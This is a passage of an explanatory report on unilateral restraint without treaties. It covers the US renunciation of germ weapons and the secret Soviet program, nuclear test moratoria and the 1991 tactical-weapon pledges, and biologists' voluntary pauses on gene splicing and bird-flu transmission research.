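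In August 1972 the United States let four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, visit former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. Opening the laboratories was the kind of checkable concession that Osgood's method called for, but a visit to a disused laboratory could not rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies.

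Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that KGB briefings had claimed the American program was continuing and the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas believes senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped but may not have told their subordinates. In that case, better verification would have helped only if its findings had reached officials who had no interest in exaggerating the threat.

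The Americans had also encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, a double agent was still telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

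Historians disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg has described its effect differently at different times. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and noted that party documents never mention the deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are little help in judging what happened in 1971. Both of his statements can be true, because false reports might have increased anthrax output in a program that would have gone ahead anyway. The CIA's hidden store cannot explain the original decision, because the store's existence became public four years later.

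### How the restraint held up

Nixon had promised that the United States would not be "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints." He said intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programs, although the CIA's representative had said at the October meeting that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 history, describes American intelligence on the subject during the 1970s as meager and often of dubious value. The United States did not know how large the Soviet program was in those years, so it did not knowingly tolerate the full program.

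In 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close its biological weapons program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that it had existed and had continued until March of that year, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories, but the negotiations over access collapsed in 1996.

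The United States did not rebuild its arsenal during any of this. Its restraint was purely voluntary for a little over five years, until the convention took force, but Washington had no clear evidence of large-scale cheating during that period. The years after 1989 are a better test of its restraint. The convention lets members withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, and a vast hidden arsenal might have qualified. Instead, Congress made the renunciation binding under domestic law. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990, made it a federal crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon.

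This persistence is less impressive because Washington placed so little value on biological weapons. On the same day, and after the same review, Nixon declined to give up chemical weapons unilaterally. Officials believed that chemical weapons had battlefield uses and that the Soviet side had larger stocks, so he renounced only their first use and kept an arsenal for retaliation, out of an inventory of about 30,000 tons.

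Nixon hoped to influence others "by the examples we set today", but his example did not restrain the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded the program it prohibited, and they faced no consequences for almost two decades. In 1991 the Soviet Union answered American nuclear cuts with cuts of its own, but the two governments had no such exchange on biological weapons.

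The argument that the renunciation laid the foundation for a norm is stronger, though it depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The British draft had almost no backing before Nixon endorsed it, and more than 180 countries now belong to the convention. The prohibition affected even the Soviet Union, which violated it. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet program was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. When the secret came out, Britain and the United States could demand that the program end because it broke a promise. American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat laboratories to civilian work, and Leitenberg found that virtually no weapons technology had spread from the program to other countries.

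Russia's compliance with the convention remains in dispute. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive program, and Russia kept its three main military laboratories closed to outsiders. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that nobody outside could tell whether offensive work continued there. Since 2021 the US government has stated in its annual arms control compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating the convention, which Russia denies.

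## Nuclear test pauses and the matched arms cuts of 1991

Nuclear rivals have held back without a treaty several times, and unlike Nixon when he gave up germ weapons, they sometimes got restraint in return. Three of the four main episodes were pauses in testing. Governments test nuclear weapons mostly to find out whether new designs work, so a pause slows the development of new weapons but leaves existing ones in place. In the fourth episode, in 1991, the American and Soviet presidents announced they would withdraw and scrap thousands of existing weapons.

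### The moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop testing, reserving the right to resume if the United States and Britain carried on. Moscow gave up little, and the announcement embarrassed the Americans, who were about to begin a long series of their own and went ahead with it. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31, the opening day of test-ban talks in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three powers hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union tested twice more just after it. Eisenhower said this released him from his offer, but he kept to it.

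Both promises then became looser. Eisenhower extended his one-year pause by two months, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to test again, promising only to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. This left unclear whether a French test would count, since France was an American ally but had promised nothing. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960. American weapons scientists also ran secret experiments in which a little nuclear material fissioned, releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved these on the grounds that they were not weapons tests.

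In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists to prepare for nuclear tests. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, passed him a note objecting, but Khrushchev rebuffed him. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing French tests and the tension over Berlin, and it did so on September 1. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year.

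The pause had lasted almost three years, about two years longer than Eisenhower first offered. American officials were angriest that Soviet scientists had prepared to resume testing for weeks while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Fifteen months later he offered one for atmospheric tests, announcing that the United States would not be the first to resume them. Other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from outside Soviet territory, so this promise needed no inspectors. In August 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

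### A pause that Washington did not match

Few governments have followed Osgood's method as closely as the Soviet Union did after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped its underground testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to continue the pause until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. It did not, but he extended the pause several times. In 1986 he also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

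The Reagan administration replied that the United States had to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union would lose little by pausing because it had just completed its own tests. It also doubted that the Soviets were complying with existing limits. A treaty signed in 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion, which would have improved verification of the cap without stopping any tests.

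The United States tested more than 20 times during the Soviet pause. In December 1986, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26, ending a unilateral pause of almost 19 months.

Gorbachev had some influence in Washington, though not on the president. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Lawmakers dropped the measure shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October, but Congress passed a similar one in 1992.

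### The pauses that lasted

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990. Protesters in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, had been campaigning against the test site there, and the republic's president closed it in August 1991. When Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, he was partly giving up tests he could no longer easily carry out. France paused its testing in April 1992.

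The American pause in nuclear testing began as a legal requirement for the president and the weapons laboratories. In September 1992 Congress voted to halt tests for nine months, then allow no more than 15 until September 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill, which also funded a giant physics laboratory in Texas, his home state.

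The law would have let his successor, Bill Clinton, resume testing in July 1993, but Clinton extended the pause and called on the other nuclear powers to join. When China tested that October, he ordered preparations for a possible American test but did not hold one. He held off again when France carried out six tests in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996. By then the laboratories were learning to maintain old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, which made it easier to continue the pause.

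The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but it has not entered into force.

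India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which satisfied the exception in the 1992 law, so no American statute has forbidden testing since then. Apart from the weak obligation not to undermine a treaty it has signed, the United States has paused testing voluntarily for 28 years. The pause has continued through six North Korean tests, the last in September 2017. However, none of these three countries was a rival whose tests could threaten the American lead. The United States has tested about 1,030 times and China 45 times, so the United States keeps an advantage if nobody tests.

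### What the presidents gave up in 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield or for war at sea, and include artillery shells, mines and depth bombs. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that each side aims at the other's homeland. In 1991, treaties covered many strategic weapons but hardly any tactical ones.

On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons from overseas and from its ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded with his own pledges on October 5. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, repeated Gorbachev's pledges on January 29, 1992, and added to them. These statements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at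 a Glance*.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched or used on land | Bring home and destroy all short-range weapons | Destroy all shells, missile warheads and mines | Reaffirmed |
| On ships and submarines | Remove in normal circumstances | Remove and put in central storage | Destroy a third |
| Air-defense missiles | No pledge | Store the warheads and destroy some | Destroy half |
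| On aircraft | Remove from land-based naval aircraft | Store those of land-based naval aircraft | Destroy half of all airborne weapons, and store the rest if the US reciprocates |

Both sides also made promises about long-range weapons. Bush took bombers off alert and cancelled several planned weapons. Gorbachev promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert and to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, although the START treaty, which the two countries had signed that July, allowed 6,000.

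The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991. It finished the withdrawals in 1992 and destroyed about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, along with all its nuclear depth bombs. By the mid-1990s it had fewer than 1,000 tactical warheads, according to the Arms Control Association. The whole American stockpile, including strategic weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. The last of the weapons covered by Bush's pledge were not dismantled until 2003.

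The United States still kept nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, where its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance, valued them as a sign of American commitment. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, list a two-thirds cut in bombs among Bush's pledges of September 27, but the cut in Europe was a NATO decision announced three weeks later. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet treats the bombs in Europe as outside the initiatives.

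### Why Bush moved first

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials held Gorbachev prisoner for three days in a failed coup, and the republics of the Soviet Union began to break away. Thousands of small "tactical" nuclear weapons were spread across those republics. Sokov and Potter describe how an opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. The Soviet military stopped that attempt and began moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics, but it had not finished when Bush announced the American withdrawal. The US government wanted the Soviets to finish quickly, and its public withdrawal gave Gorbachev a reason to order one too.

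The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose. The army kept nuclear shells and short-range missiles in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion across a border that had disappeared with German reunification in 1990. Opinion in Germany and South Korea was turning against hosting them. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had defended germ weapons in 1969, proposed deeper cuts than Bush accepted, including the destruction of every sea-based tactical nuclear weapon. Civilian officials in the Defense Department insisted on storing many of the warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles, and these stayed in storage until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them.

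A treaty on tactical nuclear weapons would have been much too slow. START had taken nine years to negotiate, and tactical weapons are harder to count because they are small and many of the guns, ships and aircraft that deliver them are also used for conventional weapons. A treaty would also have needed the Senate's approval, whereas Bush could order a withdrawal himself. He kept the planning group so small that the State Department learned of the plan only at the last moment.

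He was right about the urgency, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist less than three months after his speech. Four days before it did, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send their tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992, and all three kept the promise.

### What nobody could check

The initiatives bound the presidents politically but not legally, and, as Corin of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes, they were not verifiable. In his reply to Bush, Gorbachev also offered to negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

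Both sides pledged fractional cuts without disclosing the size of their arsenals. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 22,000 weapons. Russia said in 2004 that it had cut this arsenal by 75 percent, which would mean eliminating 9,000 weapons and keeping 3,000 at the low estimate, or eliminating about 16,500 and keeping about 5,500 at the high one. Sokov and Potter write that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, which is possible only if the Soviet arsenal was toward the top of the range.

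The two governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the ships and missiles that would carry the weapons, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by the Defense Ministry's nuclear directorate, and some of those are at naval bases. The head of the directorate said in 2007 that Russia no longer kept tactical nuclear weapons on its surface ships and submarines but could put them back if necessary. Bush had kept the same option by promising only that American ships would not carry them in normal circumstances.

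From 1997 Russia and NATO told each other only what percentage of their weapons they had cut, and the war over Kosovo ended these exchanges in 1999. In October 2004 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives. A Foreign Ministry official called them a gesture of goodwill. The US State Department complained the following June that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to its nuclear artillery shells, mines and air-defense warheads.

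Russia seems to have gone on destroying weapons after disowning the promise. In 2007 the same general said the work on land-based warheads was complete, and that the total cut of 75 percent exceeded the 64 percent promised. Sokov and Potter think Russia probably finished two or three years after it said it was no longer bound. In 2018 Russia declared the initiatives "fully relevant" again, for no obvious reason. Russia's statements changed with the political climate much more than its disposal of warheads did, which suggests it was getting rid of weapons it did not want.

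That does not settle whether Russia kept every pledge. The State Department's compliance report for 2017 did not repeat the earlier complaint, but State Department (2020) and State Department (2023) each include a section on the initiatives. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the 2020 report offered little evidence for its accusations. Without an agreed starting number or any inspections, neither government can prove its case. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* gives an estimate of 1,480 Russian tactical warheads in mid-2025. Even if that is several hundred too low, Russia has disposed of most of its tactical warheads.

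### Did the concessions draw the replies?

The events of 1991 look like a success for Osgood's theory. Bush announced a concession that left the United States able to retaliate, asked for a reply and got one in eight days. Gorbachev's list followed Bush's closely, including the separate treatment of ships and naval aircraft. After Bush announced a second round of cuts in January 1992, Yeltsin went further.

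But both sides may have wanted the cuts anyway. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier. Sokov and Potter say Moscow's motives closely matched Washington's, chiefly the fear of losing control of the warheads, and that Moscow needed to save money even more than Washington did. According to a document of October 31, 1991, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, the missiles Gorbachev offered to take off alert included some that were already out of service, so that part of his offer was not a response to Bush.

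This explanation accounts for the willingness to cut. It explains the timing less well, since Gorbachev's proposals had gone unanswered for years and the Soviet military had begun its withdrawals without ordering the destruction of whole classes of weapons. After Bush's speech, Gorbachev knew he could cut without handing the Americans an advantage, and he had something to show his own generals. He was also eager to raise his standing with Bush as his position at home weakened. Shared interests probably made the cuts possible, and Bush's announcement probably made them fast and roughly parallel.

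The failure of 1985–87 supports that reading. Gorbachev's test moratorium was smaller and easier to check than anything Bush did, and Gorbachev was more patient, but Reagan wanted to keep testing and did not reciprocate. Later attempts had mixed results. In November 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing his father's example. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two signed a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration to lower the limit on strategic warheads by about a third, but Moscow refused to discuss it without also discussing missile defense and long-range conventional weapons. Announcing a concession seems to work as a signal between governments that already want less of something, but there is little sign in these cases that it changes what a government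 wants.

The 1991 initiatives are a weak test of restraint under pressure because neither president gave up anything he thought he needed. The United States kept its tactical bombs in Europe, and Russia, whose conventional forces were decaying, kept a much larger tactical arsenal than the American one. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia has rejected American attempts to negotiate limits on that arsenal.

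### Testing and arsenals up to late 2026

Parts of the 1991 settlement no longer hold. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia had moved tactical warheads into Belarus, which had given up its Soviet ones three decades earlier. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines. Neither Russia nor the United States has returned to nuclear artillery or to Cold War numbers of warheads.

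Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023, which Putin presented as matching the American position. It remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does. President Donald Trump put the condition for that restraint in doubt on October 30, 2025, when he ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. The energy secretary said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draft proposals for possible preparations for Russian tests.

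Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. This argument for restraint is unusual because it rests entirely on the interest of the country that is ahead. It is weaker if a rival is already testing. The United States holds that a moratorium rules out any nuclear yield, and American officials have accused Russia and China of small secret tests that break this standard.

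No government has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off a large blast under the Nevada test site, but the NNSA (2026), which maintains American warheads, said the blast used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a method China is alleged to be using in secret, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock of the explosion. Better detection would make it harder to gain from hidden tests and would let a country disprove a false accusation before a rival used the accusation as a reason to test.

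The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, stopping the exchange of data, though it said it would respect the caps. Putin later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but Washington declined. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the Americans said they wanted a better agreement that included China. By August, a source had told the newspaper that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

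The United States and Russia may both still be showing some restraint. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. In June the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of arms control, wrote that the United States had kept to the treaty's limits until it expired and appeared to be doing so still. If so, it was doing so voluntarily, having refused to promise that it would. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, quoted by Mamrov (2026) in *Гатилов*, said in July that Washington was not yet talking of more warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored ones onto its missiles and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. Either side could end its restraint within months of deciding to, and without inspections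 the other might not learn of it at once.

China makes a new version of the 1991 exchange harder. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

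## Biologists' pauses on gene splicing and altered flu viruses

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They can put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it when multiplying and may make the protein it codes for, such as human insulin.

The biologists who developed gene splicing in the early 1970s faced no law on its use. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first alarm to 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor contacted Berg and insisted that they stop, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the plan. Two years later, other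 researchers showed that the technique could work with animal DNA by putting frog genes into bacteria.

### From a pause to graded containment

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

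This was unilateral restraint by people with a lot to lose, since the signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the work on moving genes between species. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but a biologist who broke the moratorium could hardly have claimed credit for the experiment without publishing it.

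About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most gene-splicing work resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists continued to defer work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, as well as batches of more than 10 liters if the product might be harmful.

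The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued stricter guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies soon required the same of scientists they funded (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). NIH enforced them by threatening to cut off a university's gene-splicing grants if any gene-splicing project there broke the rules, even one with other funding. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines.

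### What companies agreed to

Three weeks before NIH issued the guidelines, its director met about 30 representatives of drug, chemical and other companies. Some firms were already splicing genes, but the representatives hesitated to promise that they would comply. Their main concern was trade secrets, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Anyone, including a competitor, could ask to see records that a company had sent to a federal agency.

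NIH created a voluntary registration scheme in December 1978 and expanded it in January 1980. A company that joined would set up a biosafety committee like a university's and register its projects. To protect trade secrets, officials would first check whether the law might force them to release any of the company's papers and, if so, send the papers back. This made it easier for firms to take part but also let them withhold information that NIH might have needed to judge the risk.

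Companies also disliked the 10-liter limit, which affected manufacturers far more than university laboratories. A firm needed NIH's approval to exceed it and again for each further increase in scale, and many industry representatives thought the repeat approvals unnecessary. From late 1979 NIH approved batches of up to 750 liters on condition that its observers could visit the plant, and they had made at least one visit by 1981. When NIH's advisers on gene splicing began reviewing requests to exceed the limit, none of them was an expert in industrial fermentation.

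Nobody seems to have published a count of the firms that registered. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply, but gave no figures. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the guidelines, but this is weak evidence of compliance because NIH did little monitoring once it had approved a project and could not punish companies. Patricia King, a lawyer on the NIH advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to approve industrial projects without any authority over them. In May 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines compulsory for everyone, but Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, kept them voluntary for industry.

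Officials looked for other ways to influence companies. Califano asked the Food and Drug Administration to require any firm seeking approval for a gene-spliced product to show that it had followed the guidelines. Critics questioned whether the agency had the legal authority, and the expanded voluntary scheme was partly a response to that objection. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes another idea, under which the government would process patent applications faster for companies that certified they were complying.

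Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had signed on to. When other scientists criticized this, Cohen said that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a license. Yi sees little evidence that the patent made anyone more careful.

### The race for insulin

The contest to make human insulin in bacteria created commercial pressure to break the guidelines, and some of the scientists bound by them did. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier, a small ring of DNA, that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the bacteria for a time before destroying them. A writer who spent three months in a laboratory at the university reported that among the young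 scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Boyer's new company, Genentech, found a legal way around the guidelines, which were strictest for natural genes from humans and other animals because these might carry unknown viruses. Cloning the human insulin gene would have required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. As a private firm, Genentech was free to ignore the guidelines, but its first insulin work took place in Boyer's university laboratory. It hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead, and by September 1978 its scientists had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. A competing group led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to do its cloning in a high-containment laboratory in Britain. Yi argues that without Asilomar, another group might have made human insulin first.

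Some American researchers fell behind because they followed the guidelines. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, two European groups gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the United States prohibited the work. Some drug companies also had to wait while they built better containment facilities.

### Did companies comply to avoid a law?

Some local and state governments made the guidelines mandatory. In February 1977, on the advice of a citizens' study group, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), passed an ordinance that added some restrictions to the guidelines. Berkeley, California, ordered private laboratories to follow them. Several other towns passed similar measures, and Maryland and New York passed state laws.

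Congress nearly did the same for the whole country. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all gene splicing and recommended a new statute. Members introduced several bills, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium until the risks had been assessed. The two main bills, by Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. By then, experiments suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic, and scientists were lobbying hard against the stricter provisions. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much milder bill that would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

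The Office of Technology Assessment believed that the threat of a statute gave companies a reason to comply with the guidelines, as economic models of self-regulation would predict. The timing suggests that they had other reasons too. NIH opened its registration scheme after the main bills had stalled, and there is no sign that firms abandoned the guidelines once legislation became less likely.

Firms also had to consider lawsuits, because if an engineered organism hurt someone, a court would probably use the guidelines to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Compliance was also getting cheaper. By late 1980 researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and the rules for large batches resembled precautions that drug makers already took to keep their products pure. Fear of Congress may have persuaded companies to accept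 the guidelines at first, but over time companies had less reason to drop them. The agency worried more about newcomers, who had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable and might cut corners to catch up.

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making NIH's gene-splicing guidelines voluntary for everyone. NIH's advisers rejected the proposal and kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. The guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance.

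### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. That December an American advisory panel urged journals to leave out the details, in case someone used them to start a pandemic.

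Both men and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on January 20, 2012, in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They would stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experimenting with the strains that already spread between ferrets. The only earlier suspension of this kind in American biomedicine was the one on recombinant DNA, according to *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012). The signers wanted to give governments time to discuss the work, and then extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety and security.

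Those reviews moved at different speeds and reached different conclusions. Canada's public health agency decided that such viruses required the highest level of containment, while Dutch advisers thought an enhanced version of the second-highest was enough. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists whose own governments had approved the work should go ahead. In January 2013, about a year after the moratorium began, the researchers declared it over. They said that some countries had met its aims and others were close, and that the benefits of studying a virus able to spread between mammals outweighed the risks because one might emerge in nature anyway. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that laboratories with American funding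 still had to wait for a decision from the US government.

The next month, the US health department announced that it would fund such H5N1 experiments only after a special review of their risks and benefits. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted that halt in December 2017 and replaced it with another form of case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy. He also asked for a plan to control privately funded work, which funding rules do not cover, although suppliers that screen DNA orders may detect some of it.

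### Why the pauses held

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. In both cases, the scientists closest to the work signed the call to stop, so their rivals had less reason to fear that someone would get ahead. Most of these scientists depended on public grants and on publication in a few journals. *Science* and *Nature* had planned to print the flu papers without key details, which showed that editors could deny researchers part of their reward. The journals published both papers in full in mid-2012, after the advisory panel changed its mind.

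Each pause was also expected to be short. The 1974 signers set no end date, but they called for a meeting within months, and the flu researchers promised only 60 days. A scientist who could expect to resume soon had little to gain by cheating. The flu pause ran far past its deadline, but by October its leaders were pressing to end it. After Asilomar, when the restrictions had no fixed end and insulin was expected to bring large profits, some biologists broke the rules and others looked for ways around them.

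### Who decided what counted as a risk

Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists judged their own work and left out the hardest questions. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of people and military uses of gene splicing. The secret Soviet weapons program was already pursuing military uses. As late as 1982, NIH's advisers declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines because they thought the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work.

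The committee that drafted the NIH guidelines had only one member who was not a scientist. Forty-eight biologists petitioned NIH in 1975 to broaden the committee's membership and complained that a draft of the guidelines was weaker than what participants had agreed to at Asilomar. Commercial interests also got little attention, and few researchers learned of Stanford's patent application until after the Asilomar meeting.

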